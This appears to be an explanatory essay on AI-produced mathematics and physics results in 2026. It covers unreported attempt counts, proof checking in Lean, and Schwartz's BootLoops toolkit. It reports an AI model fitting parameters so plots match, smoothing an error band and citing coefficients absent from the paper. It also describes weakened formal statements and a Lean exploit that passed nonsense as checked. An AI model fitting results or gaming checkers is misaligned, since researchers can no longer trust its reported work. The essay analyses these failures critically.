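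Output rose between March and May as the models and the software around them changed, though the problems and their readers changed little. This counts against the strong form of the claim that problem selection and evaluation harnesses are the binding constraint on AI-driven research.

OpenAI's May result concerned the unit distance problem, which is to find the maximum number of pairs among *n* points in the plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had generally believed the answer Erdős conjectured in 1946. An OpenAI model disproved it with tools from algebraic number theory, and the mathematician Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, the company was evaluating a general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős problems and had not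 singled this one out.

Problems were easier to find than ways to check solutions. Price asks one chatbot for a solution, has a fresh chatbot criticise it, and repeats this until the argument seems to hold. But Price says he lacks the mathematics to verify the result, and relies on Barreto to find experts who will. Bloom complains about papers of 100 to 200 pages that AI proved, checked and wrote up, and that no person has read or will read.

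### Counting the failures

Suppose one company tries 20 problems and solves 10, while another tries 500 and solves 10. If both announce only their successes, the announcements look the same. But a mathematician with a similar problem has a 50% chance of getting a solution from the first company's model and a 2% chance from the second's. Omitting the number of problems tried, called the attempt denominator, creates selection bias because readers see only the successes.

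Tao warned in March that an AI tool solved any given Erdős problem 1% or 2% of the time in systematic studies, but that companies could "buy scale" and pick out the successes. At a 2% success rate, a run on 50 problems has a 64% chance of solving at least one, and a run on 500 solves ten on average. Tao expected the same pattern with more prestigious problems. A few would be solved with great publicity, and most people who then tried the tools on their own favourite problem would be disappointed.

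OpenAI's August release shows how much can depend on the unreported number of problems attempted. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the token cost of finding all ten solutions at roughly $2,000. The Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumour that the team had tried about 500 problems to get them. If that is true, and a failure costs as much as a success, the whole run cost about $100,000, or $10,000 per solution instead of $200. A company can easily afford either amount, but the two figures give outsiders very different impressions of what the model can do.

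On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published a much larger release of 722 manuscripts containing solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI estimates in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its subscription service for heavy users. The company also released formal versions of many of the proofs and ten summaries of the model's reasoning.

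The three runs with a known denominator compare as follows:

| Run | Problems tried | Problems with new results | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, January 2026 | 700 | 4 | 0.6% |
| Google DeepMind, May 2026 | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | about 4,000 | 372 | 9% |

The models surely improved over these months, but we can't tell from the table by how much. OpenAI's 372 includes problems on which the model only made progress, while the Google DeepMind figures count solutions. The May team also used only problems already written in formal logic, while OpenAI's 4,000 spanned many subjects. The same model has a higher success rate on a list with more neglected problems.

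A success rate can also be based on attempts instead of problems. Litt predicted that models would settle some mildly interesting conjectures at "pass at 1 million", where one success in a million tries counts. By that measure, a model could solve every problem on a list and still be useless to anyone who tries each problem only ten times. Because OpenAI's October results mostly took one prompt each, its 9% is closer to what an ordinary user of the same model would see.

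The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes this to a sign error that invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. A Chinese news report, 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), adds that OpenAI revised 14 others to repair proofs, correct statements or clarify assumptions. The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release. This figure includes only the errors OpenAI had dealt with in the first days, so the true number is probably higher. The shared error also shows a risk of releasing hundreds of results at once, since one mistake can invalidate several manuscripts that build on one another.

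### Unsolved problems with a built-in check

Proofs are slow to read, and although a proof assistant can check that a proof establishes its formal statement, somebody must still confirm that the statement captures the original problem. Epoch AI's benchmark FrontierMath: Open Problems avoids most of this work by including only unsolved research problems whose answers an ordinary program can check. Because the problems are unsolved, a model that solves one also produces new mathematics.

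The mathematician who contributes a problem also writes the program that verifies answers to it. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI and reviews every problem, says that contributors can work in parallel and that some use AI to write their programs. He says the bottleneck is "having the idea for the problem", and he doubts that AI systems are good at finding suitable ones. A problem has to be unsolved, reasonably interesting and checkable by a program, constraints that Burnham calls "somewhat unnatural".

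This is direct testimony that problems were scarcer than harnesses, from someone who has to obtain both. But it concerns a narrow kind of problem. Mathematics has plenty of interesting unsolved questions, and most fail Burnham's test because the answer would be a long proof. Epoch AI lacks questions that are both interesting and checkable, which fits the version of the strong form that treats problems and harnesses as a single input.

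### Why Tao thinks promising problems are scarce

In March, Tao said that AI had made ideas take almost no effort to produce and that science now had to catch up on verifying and evaluating them. On 8 September, he shifted his emphasis to an earlier stage of research, writing that identifying a promising problem is now the "scarce and precious resource".

Tao argues that in many areas of mathematics, AI tools have reduced the differences between easy and hard problems, and that these differences used to help mathematicians find promising new ones. Hard problems still exist, and some questions are undecidable, meaning that no proof can settle them within the accepted rules. But nobody can see where the boundary lies between the problems AI can solve and the hard ones.

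In March, Tao had compared the same difficulty to climbing in a mountain range at night. The walls range from three feet to a mile high, and nobody can tell how high each one is. AI tools are like machines that can jump two metres, higher than any person, so they clear the low walls but leave no handholds on the high ones. A mathematician may therefore spend a year on a problem that a machine could have solved in an afternoon.

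It is hard to tell which problems the models can solve, partly because the models keep changing. Tao also blames the companies, which refuse to disclose their negative results or how they reached their solutions. A published list of failures would show which problems were too hard for the models. OpenAI's October figure is a partial step, but it gives only a total of 4,000 and doesn't identify the 3,600 or so problems that went unsolved. Even a full list would go out of date quickly, since the stall on the Erdős problems ended within about two months.

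Tao wrote that even a rumour of someone working on a problem can now draw a massive AI effort that solves it before the original project reaches its full potential. Mathematicians may therefore stop sharing promising directions, which would reverse centuries of open science. Good problems would then become even scarcer, because researchers who could have built on an idea would never hear of it.

### A rumour and a blunt request

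Tao wrote this on the day that OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as water and air flow. Whether their solutions always stay smooth is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000, offering a million dollars for each. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, about 10,000 agents proved in 88 hours that a smooth outside force can drive a fluid to a singularity, where some quantity becomes infinite. Formalising and checking the proof took another 17 hours. The result settles versions of the problem that include such a force, but the unforced version, which most people mean by "the Navier–Stokes problem", remains open.

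The Clay Mathematics Institute had chosen the problem 26 years earlier, so OpenAI needed no special insight to select it. Finding a promising approach was much harder, and other mathematicians were already pursuing one. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a way to produce singularities with an irregular force. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge extended this method to smooth forces, working for about a year with commercially available agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. By mid-August they had results for two related systems of equations, which they posted the day before OpenAI's announcement.

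Buckmaster says that OpenAI's run began after word of this progress reached the company. OpenAI says that its investigation ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts to Codex, its coding agent. Both statements could be true, since word can spread without anybody reading a prompt. If Buckmaster is right, the run is a clear example of what Tao fears, and the scarce input was knowing that the problem had become reachable. If the company's agents started without that hint, they needed only a famous problem and a great deal of computing.

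Computing power mattered on either account. The run produced about 130 billion tokens of output, which would cost several million to about ten million dollars at list prices, according to an outside estimate. Buckmaster and Alpöge had good judgement about the problem and had machine-checked proofs of their related results, but they were still verifying a result for a weakened form of Navier–Stokes when OpenAI announced its proof. Given so large a difference in resources, problems and harnesses were probably not the only inputs in short supply.

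The other case is from August 2026. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, an Anthropic employee with no training in mathematics told an unreleased Claude model to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, and made none of the mathematical decisions. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function all lie on one line. Claude did not prove the hypothesis, but it did prove that more than 66% of these zeros lie on the line. The best earlier result, from 2020, was about 42%.

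Claude generated more than 600 initial ideas, coordinated about 60 further agents and wrote about 31 million tokens, less than 1/4,000 of the Navier–Stokes output. It also replaced a request it could not fulfil with one it could. That is a form of problem selection, although in March Tao had described AI tools as very bad at identifying intermediate stages to work on. Claude did not have to invent this intermediate stage, because mathematicians had long measured progress on the hypothesis by the share of zeros on the line, and there was already a record to beat.

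The person who made the request only named a famous problem. Afterwards, mathematicians read and condensed the argument, reviewers checked it for gaps, and the proof assistant Lean verified a formal version.

### Old questions and new ones

These cases suggest that an AI company has plenty of problems already known to be important. Tao estimated in March that about 600 Erdős problems remained open, and in August there were 652 because Bloom had kept adding to the collection. OpenAI found 4,000 problems for a single release. A model that solved 18% of them instead of 9% would have doubled the number of results, but so would another 4,000 problems of the same kind. It therefore matters whether OpenAI had run out of suitable problems, which we can't tell from the size of its list.

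Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, stopped trying once AI started to solve them because "there is no point anymore." For Alon, a problem is worth choosing only if AI won't solve it first, and by Tao's argument nobody can tell which problems those are. This kind of scarcity limits how many good projects are left for people, not how many theorems AI proves, so Tao's remark is weaker support for the claim about AI-driven research than it first appears.

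The mathematician Henry Cohn argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) that people who lack crucial understanding cannot work out what they need to know. They therefore cannot simply submit questions and collect answers, because they will ask the wrong questions if they don't know why the earlier answers hold. If Cohn is right, a large stock of proofs that nobody understands will do little to produce new problems.

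The unit distance result shows that an AI proof can lead to new work when people do absorb it. Nine mathematicians published a companion paper with comments on the proof and a streamlined version of it, and others improved the result within weeks. Four mathematicians, including Bloom, then used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of sets of numbers. All this followed from one proof that attracted unusual attention, and it would be much harder to give 722 manuscripts the same attention.

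### The declaration of the Fields medallists

On 11 September 2026, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published a declaration, which one of them posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). It says that AI companies are harming mathematics by pushing to use its problems as a benchmark. It describes famous problems as landmarks whose solutions were a sure sign of new insight, which mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying until students could learn it from a textbook. The declaration calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and warns that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop.

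The objection resembles the one to a scorer that a program search exploits. When people solved the problems, a solution was good evidence of understanding, because there was hardly any other way to reach one. A model can produce a proof without anyone gaining that understanding, and the number of solved problems then stops measuring the understanding mathematicians wanted. Students also lose a way to build skills, since supervisors often choose problems for that purpose, whether or not the answer matters.

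According to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), more than 7,000 people had signed the statement by 18 September. Gowers, a Fields medallist, did not sign and published his reasons. Timothy Nguyen, a Google DeepMind researcher writing in a personal capacity, replied that the objections "will not age well". Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but notes that mathematicians have already adapted to computer-assisted proofs and to arguments too long for any one person to absorb. Many mathematicians may have to work together to interpret what AI produces, as they sometimes do for human work.

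Before the declaration, mathematicians had accused OpenAI of research misconduct over its August results. The company told Scientific American that it took responsibility for the results' correctness and was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians (*OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, 2026). On 21 September, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (2026) announced its creation at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. OpenAI says it drew on this independent group's advice for the October release.

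Some mathematicians dispute that the company followed the advice. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) points out that the group's first advisory statement opened by saying companies should not test advanced mathematical problems on internal models. "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done," the association wrote, and it urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. OpenAI's statement on the release does not mention the declaration but defends the practice, saying the company needs to keep evaluating internal models on mathematics and other sciences to develop better tools for scientists. The company also promises to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes to help people understand the major results AI produces.

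## Proof checkers as the test of a result

Referees would need years to read the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released in October, so confidence in the results depends heavily on the formal proofs that came with many of the manuscripts. OpenAI wrote these proofs in Lean, a programming language that is also a proof assistant. Leo de Moura introduced Lean at Microsoft in 2013. Hales (2026) describes it in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* as the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians.

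### How Lean checks a proof

Stating the theorem that the square of an odd number is odd in Lean first requires a definition of "odd". A number *n* is odd if there is a whole number *k* with *n* = 2*k* + 1. The formal statement is then that if *n* is odd, so is *n*².

The proof is an object in the same language, called a proof term. This one takes the *k* for which *n* = 2*k* + 1 and returns 2*k*² + 2*k*, the corresponding number for *n*², together with a calculation showing that (2*k* + 1)² = 2(2*k*² + 2*k*) + 1. A small program called the kernel checks that the term proves the statement, using only the rules of logic, a few axioms and results it has already accepted.

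People rarely write proof terms by hand. They use commands called tactics, which search for a term, and language models now write the tactics. Lecture notes from MIT describe everything outside the kernel, including AI-written code, as "untrusted search". If the search produces an invalid term, the kernel rejects it. *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) shows that Lean also lets authors leave gaps by writing "sorry" in place of any proof, so anyone checking a finished proof has to make sure that no "sorry" remains.

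Most proofs also rely on Mathlib, a shared library with more than 700 contributors. According to Hales, it contains over 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems, and new proofs can use any of them without reproving the theorems.

### One harness for almost every problem

For FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, somebody had to write a scorer for each new problem. Lean's kernel checks proofs the same way whether the theorem is about prime numbers or fluid flow, so the harness is ready once somebody has written the theorem's statement in Lean.

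The kernel accepts almost no wrong proofs of a fixed formal statement, unlike the checker in the earlier arithmetic, which accepted some wrong answers. A model can therefore fail thousands of times without weakening the evidence from the attempt that succeeds.

With a proof checker, people also have much less to read. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Few people can follow the proof line by line, but the statement is short, and a person only has to confirm that the Lean version means the same thing.

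### What "checked in Lean" establishes

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, runs the Xena Project, which teaches mathematicians to use Lean. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives four questions to ask about a Lean proof, especially one written by AI. Does the formal statement match the written one? Does the code compile? Which axioms does the proof use? Does a second, independent kernel also accept the proof?

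The question about axioms matters because a proof can look finished when it isn't. In September 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, which presented a few lines of nonsense that Lean displayed as checked. The lines exploited a bug in how Lean extracts part of a string. For a position far beyond the end of the string, Lean's logical definition returned an empty string, while the compiled code returned the whole string. Together, these results implied that an empty string equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which any statement can be proved.

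The proof used a command that tells Lean to trust compiled code, so the kernel was not at fault. The use of this command appeared as an extra entry in the proof's list of axioms. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug. The kernel has also had a bug, however, which is why a second kernel is useful.

A computer can answer the last three questions, but somebody who understands the mathematics has to answer the first, which may also be where most failures occur. The website Artificial Wasteland checked its own 26 Lean files against all four questions, and *The Footprint Moved* reports that six kernels accepted every file. But 13 statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved.

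Xena found that about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its headline Lean theorem is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main results. Buzzard had no reason to expect the other files to fail the tests, but by mid-November nobody had tested them systematically.

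### How a small change makes a hard statement easy

In 2013, Yitang Zhang proved a celebrated theorem about gaps between primes:

*There is a number C such that, for every n, two primes larger than n differ by at most C.*

Moving one phrase gives:

*For every n, there is a number C such that two primes larger than n differ by at most C.*

In the first version, the same *C* must work for every *n*. In the second, *C* can depend on *n*, so one can prove it in a line by picking any two primes larger than *n* and letting *C* be their difference. Lean would correctly accept that proof, and a careless reader could mistake it for a proof of Zhang's theorem.

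Leaving out a condition can also make a statement false. Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but lets the numbers be zero, and since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, no proof of it can pass the checker. With an open conjecture, though, a model could disprove the faulty version and appear to have found a counterexample to a famous problem.

For Erdős problem 124, a proof of an easier version passed the check. The problem starts with several chosen whole numbers, each at least 3, and a list of the powers of each. It asks whether every large enough number is a sum of entries from these lists, with each entry used at most once. The values of 1/(*d* − 1) for the chosen numbers *d* must add up to at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7, these values are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which add up to exactly 1.

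The difficulty depends on whether the lists start with 1, the zeroth power of every number. If they do, there is a short proof:

1. Merge the lists in increasing order. For 3, 4 and 7, this gives 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on.
2. Every whole number is a sum of entries if no entry is more than 1 larger than the total of the entries before it.
3. Take any entry *N*. The powers of *d* that are smaller than *N* add up to at least (*N* − 1)/(*d* − 1).
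4. Adding these amounts for all the chosen numbers gives at least *N* − 1, so *N* passes the test in step 2.

If the lists start with the first powers instead, the same calculation for 3, 4 and 7 guarantees a total of only *N* − 4, so the argument fails. The chosen numbers must now have no common factor, since sums of multiples of 3, for example, are multiples of 3. Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li posed this harder version in 1996. Erdős later restated the problem without the condition on common factors.

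In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved the easier version in Lean. Vlad Tenev, a co-founder of Harmonic, announced the result as the solution to a problem open for nearly 30 years. The proof was correct, but it left the 1996 version unsolved.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995, in 129 pages that relied on decades of other work. In 2024, Buzzard began a project to formalize a modern version of the proof, with funding until 2029. In August 2026, dozens of agents running Anthropic's model Claude formalized a complete proof in 11 days. Their formalization has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code.

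Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally suggested priorities, but wrote no other mathematics. The AI agents followed a published account of Wiles's argument, so only the formal check of the proof was new.

Anthropic says the first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded with Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University that organises a project as a tree of statements. Each agent proves one statement by assuming the statements below it, which other agents work on. This provides a measure of progress that a single pass-or-fail verdict on the whole theorem would not. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia laboratory involved, says the platform also tracks which theorems depend on which.

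An agent could still waste days trying to prove a false statement, because the kernel only rejects failed proofs and doesn't show that no proof exists. Other agents therefore usually reviewed each statement before anyone tried to prove it, but their reviews were less reliable than the nearly perfect proof checker. On the last day, one reviewer passed a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only argued in words.

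The agents' estimates of difficulty were often far too high. On the morning of the fifth day, they estimated in their shared plan that the rest of a major theorem by Barry Mazur would take one to three weeks. That evening, they finished the part they needed.

Because Prove2Me checks each statement separately, the team recompiled everything and then built the whole tree as one project. Two outside tools, a second kernel and comparator, also checked the result. Lean's documentation recommends comparator when someone might be trying to cheat. It replays the proof through the kernel and confirms that the theorem proved matches one in a file that a person trusts. For Fermat's Last Theorem, that file is short enough to read in a minute, and no mistaken definition elsewhere in the 13 million lines can weaken the theorem stated there.

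### The classification of finite simple groups

A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and their classification is a theorem that lists them. About 100 mathematicians proved it in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages.

韩 (2026) reported on 3 September, in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, that a team led from Tsinghua University had formalized four of the theorems needed for the full classification. A team member said that completing it was still a huge distance away. On 26 October, the company Axiom announced that it had finished formalizing the classification. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days.

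| Formalization | Effort | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture, on packing spheres | about 20 work-years | about 500,000 |
| Four theorems used in the classification | 7 months, with AI | about 994,000 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 11 days, dozens of agents | about 13 million |
| Classification of finite simple groups | 24 days, dozens of agents | about 43.1 million |

Lines of code are a poor measure of how much mathematics a project contains, because AI-written proofs are repetitive. Hales describes an AI-written proof on packing spheres in 24 dimensions that shrank from 500,000 lines to 200,000 after pruning.

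The classification project also found errors in the published proof. 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) reports 34 major logical errors. The most important was in John Walter's 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key part of the classification. A step in that proof fails for PSL₂(49), a simple group built from 2 × 2 matrices. The specialists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon worked with Axiom on a replacement that used a theory Solomon had developed in 1976. Cook's *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) states that the theorem is true despite the error in Walter's proof.

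The Tsinghua team also found faults, including conflicting definitions in two standard sources. Human readers tend to correct such faults without noticing. In this respect, Lean tested the classification better than decades of expert reading had.

The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups is harder to trust than that of Fermat's Last Theorem. The list includes 26 exceptional groups that fit no general pattern, and most of them are not yet in Mathlib. Axiom's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the exceptional groups. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) describes a project to formalize only the definitions and the statement.

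Buzzard says the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's code proves it. If the code had defined one of the 26 groups incorrectly, the real group would be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. A definition that was too broad could still go undetected. The proof is reassuring because mathematicians already believed the classification. With an open problem, a surprisingly easy proof may instead be a sign that the statement is wrong.

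### Is the harness getting cheaper?

These projects show that putting a known proof into Lean now costs much less than it did. The Fermat run used about six billion output tokens, which would cost roughly $300,000 at the list price of a comparable model. Twenty work-years of a mathematician's time would cost several times as much. In a smaller experiment, Anthropic researchers used three personal subscriptions over three days to formalize Vinogradov's theorem (every large enough odd number is a sum of three primes).

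Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, says that formalizing a paper with AI was far from trivial in February and became much easier over the next nine months. About ten hours of classes were enough for Taylor to check with confidence that the AI had formalized the papers correctly. This is a difficulty for the weak form of the claim, because checking a proof has become easier along with finding one.

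A formal proof is mainly a candidate that the harness checks. The reusable parts of the harness are the kernel, the definitions and the library of earlier results, and the large projects have added less to these than their size suggests. About two in five of the theorem statements in the Fermat files are word-for-word copies of statements in other files, and many of the major theorems are stated only in the restricted form the proof needed. Moving to a newer version of Lean meant repairing 19% of the proof files individually. Compiling the whole proof takes nearly six hours on a machine with 96 processor cores, and Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory.

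Buzzard told Anthropic that AI formalizations were now robust enough to build on. Six weeks later, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) wrote in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that the Fermat code probably has little ongoing value. These judgements are compatible. The Fermat proof is itself built in many layers, but other mathematicians need general theorems they can read and reuse. The article also describes a project on packing spheres in eight dimensions, whose members found it easier to discard AI-generated code and start again, still with AI's help, than to clean it up.

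Axiom has since tried to build something more reusable, which *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes as a single library of about 16 million lines covering a standard 7,500-page reference on algebraic geometry. This adds to the evaluation harness because it lets people state and check problems that they previously could not. Its value depends on whether the definitions are right and whether people use them. Mathlib requires human review of contributions, and more than 2,600 were waiting by mid-2026. It is short of people who can judge whether a definition is correct and useful.

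### What the checker favours

Lean works best for theorems with short statements in subjects that Mathlib already covers. Elsewhere, even stating the problem can be a large project. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a Millennium Prize problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib.

Lean can check that a definition or conjecture is well formed, but not that it is worth having. Its kernel accepts a proof that 2 = 2 just as it accepts one of Fermat's Last Theorem. The value of a definition, like that of a new concept such as entropy, may only become clear years later. Avigad and colleagues say that part of the joy of formalizing by hand is discovering how to improve such concepts.

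A proof checker also doesn't assess exposition, and a formal proof doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is right. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations does not correspond to its written proof. An AI translating a faulty argument can repair or replace it until Lean accepts the result. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that faithfully resolving ambiguity in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result concerns all possible texts and doesn't prevent an expert from checking a particular statement.

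Avigad and colleagues have little doubt that the Navier–Stokes result is correct, though they call the written proof mostly incomprehensible. Readers can rely on the Lean version to know whether the theorem is true, but to learn from the argument they have to work through a paper that nobody has checked in the same way. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, accepts results verified in Lean but calls doing so "basically an appeal to authority" in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Friedman does not claim to *know* that OpenAI's results are true without having studied them.

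## Choosing problems to fit a tool: BootLoops in physics and beyond

Most calculations in theoretical physics rely on approximations, and a proof assistant can't verify that an approximation is good. A physicist who gives such a calculation to a model usually has to check the answer personally. In March 2026, Matthew Schwartz, a particle theorist at Harvard, published an account of doing this. By October he had changed both how he checked the model's work and how he chose problems for it.

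### A problem the supervisor could have solved

*Vibe physics* (Schwartz, 2026) describes supervising Claude Opus 4.5 on a calculation about the C-parameter, which measures the shape of the debris when electrons and positrons collide. The aim was to fix the prediction at a kink in the C-parameter's distribution called the Sudakov shoulder, where the usual approximations break down. Schwartz chose the kind of problem he gives second-year graduate students, with established methods and a clear endpoint. He was confident that he could do the calculation himself, so he could check every step.

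When he put the whole task into one prompt, every leading model failed. He then guided Claude through a plan of 102 smaller tasks, using only text prompts and never editing a file. After three days Claude had a 20-page draft that looked professional. The project took two weeks in all, instead of the usual year, and went through more than 110 drafts and 36 million tokens. Much of that time went on finding out what was wrong with the draft:

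- Claude had adjusted parameters to make its plots match, instead of looking for the mistake that kept them apart.
- It left one source of uncertainty out of an error band because the variations looked too large, then smoothed the curve.
- The central formula, on which all the later results depended, was wrong because Claude had copied it from a different physical system. Schwartz needed hours to establish this and one short prompt to get it fixed.
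- Documents that supposedly verified the formulas contained coefficients that were not in the paper.

Schwartz also had GPT and Gemini check the calculations. They caught some errors, but in a few places all three models missed the same terms. Claude could not identify which standard cross-checks to run. Once Schwartz named one, Claude ran it in about five minutes, whereas a student who had to learn the method might need two weeks.

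The finished paper contains a new factorization theorem, which lets physicists split a complicated process into parts and calculate each one separately. Schwartz had served as the evaluation harness, which he could do only in his own specialty and only as fast as he could read.

### How BootLoops computes an integral

On 1 October 2026, Schwartz released BootLoops, an open-source toolkit of exact-calculation programs that a model operates and extends. According to *BootLoops* (Schwartz, 2026), a person sets the targets and standards, the model plans the calculation and runs the programs, and the programs compute every number, so that "no result rests on the model's judgment".

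The toolkit began with Feynman integrals. Physicists predict the outcome of a particle collision by adding up contributions from diagrams, each of which stands for an integral. Diagrams with more closed loops give finer corrections and harder integrals. Numerical methods can usually evaluate one of these integrals at a chosen point to as many digits as anyone wants. Physicists would also like a closed form, meaning a formula in terms of known functions that holds at every point. BootLoops looks for one as follows:

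1. Programs work out from the diagram where the integral could become singular, which limits the functions that can appear in the answer.
2. The model proposes a set of allowed functions, and the toolkit combines them into a general formula with an unknown coefficient for each.
3. Symmetries and other exact constraints cut the number of unknowns to between 100 and 1,000, and sometimes settle the answer outright.
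4. Programs evaluate the integral very precisely at several points and use the values to fix the remaining unknowns.
5. Other programs identify the constants by searching for whole-number relations. A number *x* that begins 1.6449340668 satisfies 6*x* − π² = 0 to that precision, for example, so it is probably π²/6. With only a few digits, many relations fit by accident.
6. The finished formula must agree to at least 30 digits with a separate numerical evaluation, at points that played no part in deriving it.

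Two unrelated numbers agree to 30 digits with a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰, so even a trillion wrong formulas would have only about a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance of producing an accidental match.

The calculation rules out coincidence but not a bug that affects both sides of the comparison. The same numerical method often produces both the values used to fit the formula and those used to test it, although the test starts from a separate simplification of the integral. Comparison with other physicists' published solutions gives better protection against shared errors. BootLoops has found closed forms for 30 integrals. Fifteen of these had published solutions, which Schwartz used only in the final comparison, and all 15 agreed. He found no earlier solution for the other 15. He notes that agreement to many digits is strong numerical evidence but not a proof.

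When the toolkit lacks an operation, the model writes a program for it, tests it on cases with known answers, and adds it to the toolkit. The Feynman integrals alone required about a hundred new programs. For exhaustive searches, Schwartz recommends planting an artificial solution to see whether the program finds it. Otherwise, a program that skipped some cases without warning could miss a solution and report that none exists.

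These rules make the earlier kind of cheating much harder. A smoothed error band only had to look right to Schwartz, but a formula adjusted to look plausible would fail by the third or fourth digit.

But they don't account for all of the improvement. DeepTech's *哈佛物理教授用Claude三个月横扫18个领域36个难题后，他总结出了一套可复现的AI科研框架* (2026) reports that Schwartz had moved to a newer model, Claude Fable 5. The model took about 20 minutes to reproduce a result from one of his old papers, for which he had spent weeks writing the program. BootLoops is also mainly an agent harness, though it has checking programs built in. Better generation therefore still raised output, contrary to the strong form of the claim.

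### From collisions to coin tosses

The toolkit spread beyond physics because the same integrals turn up elsewhere. Suppose a coin lands heads 8 times in 10. If the coin is fair, the probability of that exact sequence is 1/2¹⁰ = 1/1,024. If the coin has an unknown bias *x*, and every value of *x* is equally likely beforehand, the probability is

∫₀¹ *x*⁸(1 − *x*)² d*x* = 1/495

The sequence is therefore about 2.1 times as probable under the second hypothesis, which is weak evidence of bias. Statisticians call each probability the evidence for its hypothesis. The integrand is a product of the polynomials *x* and 1 − *x*, each raised to the number of times its outcome occurred. A Feynman integral can take the same form, with properties of the diagram in place of the counts.

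Larger versions of the coin problem appear wherever scientists compare models of counted data. Biologists who reconstruct family trees from DNA have estimated such integrals by random sampling for thirty years. Schwartz computes some of them as exact fractions. This can show that two trees are exactly tied, which sampling cannot establish. But the computation required grows steeply with the number of species, and the exact method covers trees of four or five species.

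Schwartz knew that his integrals were useful in cosmology and string theory. According to DeepTech, Claude pointed out the link to statistics. He then reversed the usual order of research by asking Claude to look for questions in other fields that the toolkit could already handle. In the first project, he had started with a question and struggled to get the model to answer it. Schwartz (2026) calls the new kind of problem "Claude-shaped" in *Claude-shaped science*. In three months, he and 19 collaborators went from about 400 candidate problems to 36 manuscripts in 18 fields, including ecology, economics and linguistics. That is 9% of the candidates, but it isn't a success rate, since the group may have dropped many of the others without trying to solve them.

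Claude's choices were sometimes too cautious even in physics. It tended to choose integrals whose answers involve only logarithms and related functions, until Schwartz pushed it towards elliptic functions, which are much harder. Seventeen of the 30 solved integrals belong to the elliptic class.

### Tree counts from Barro Colorado Island

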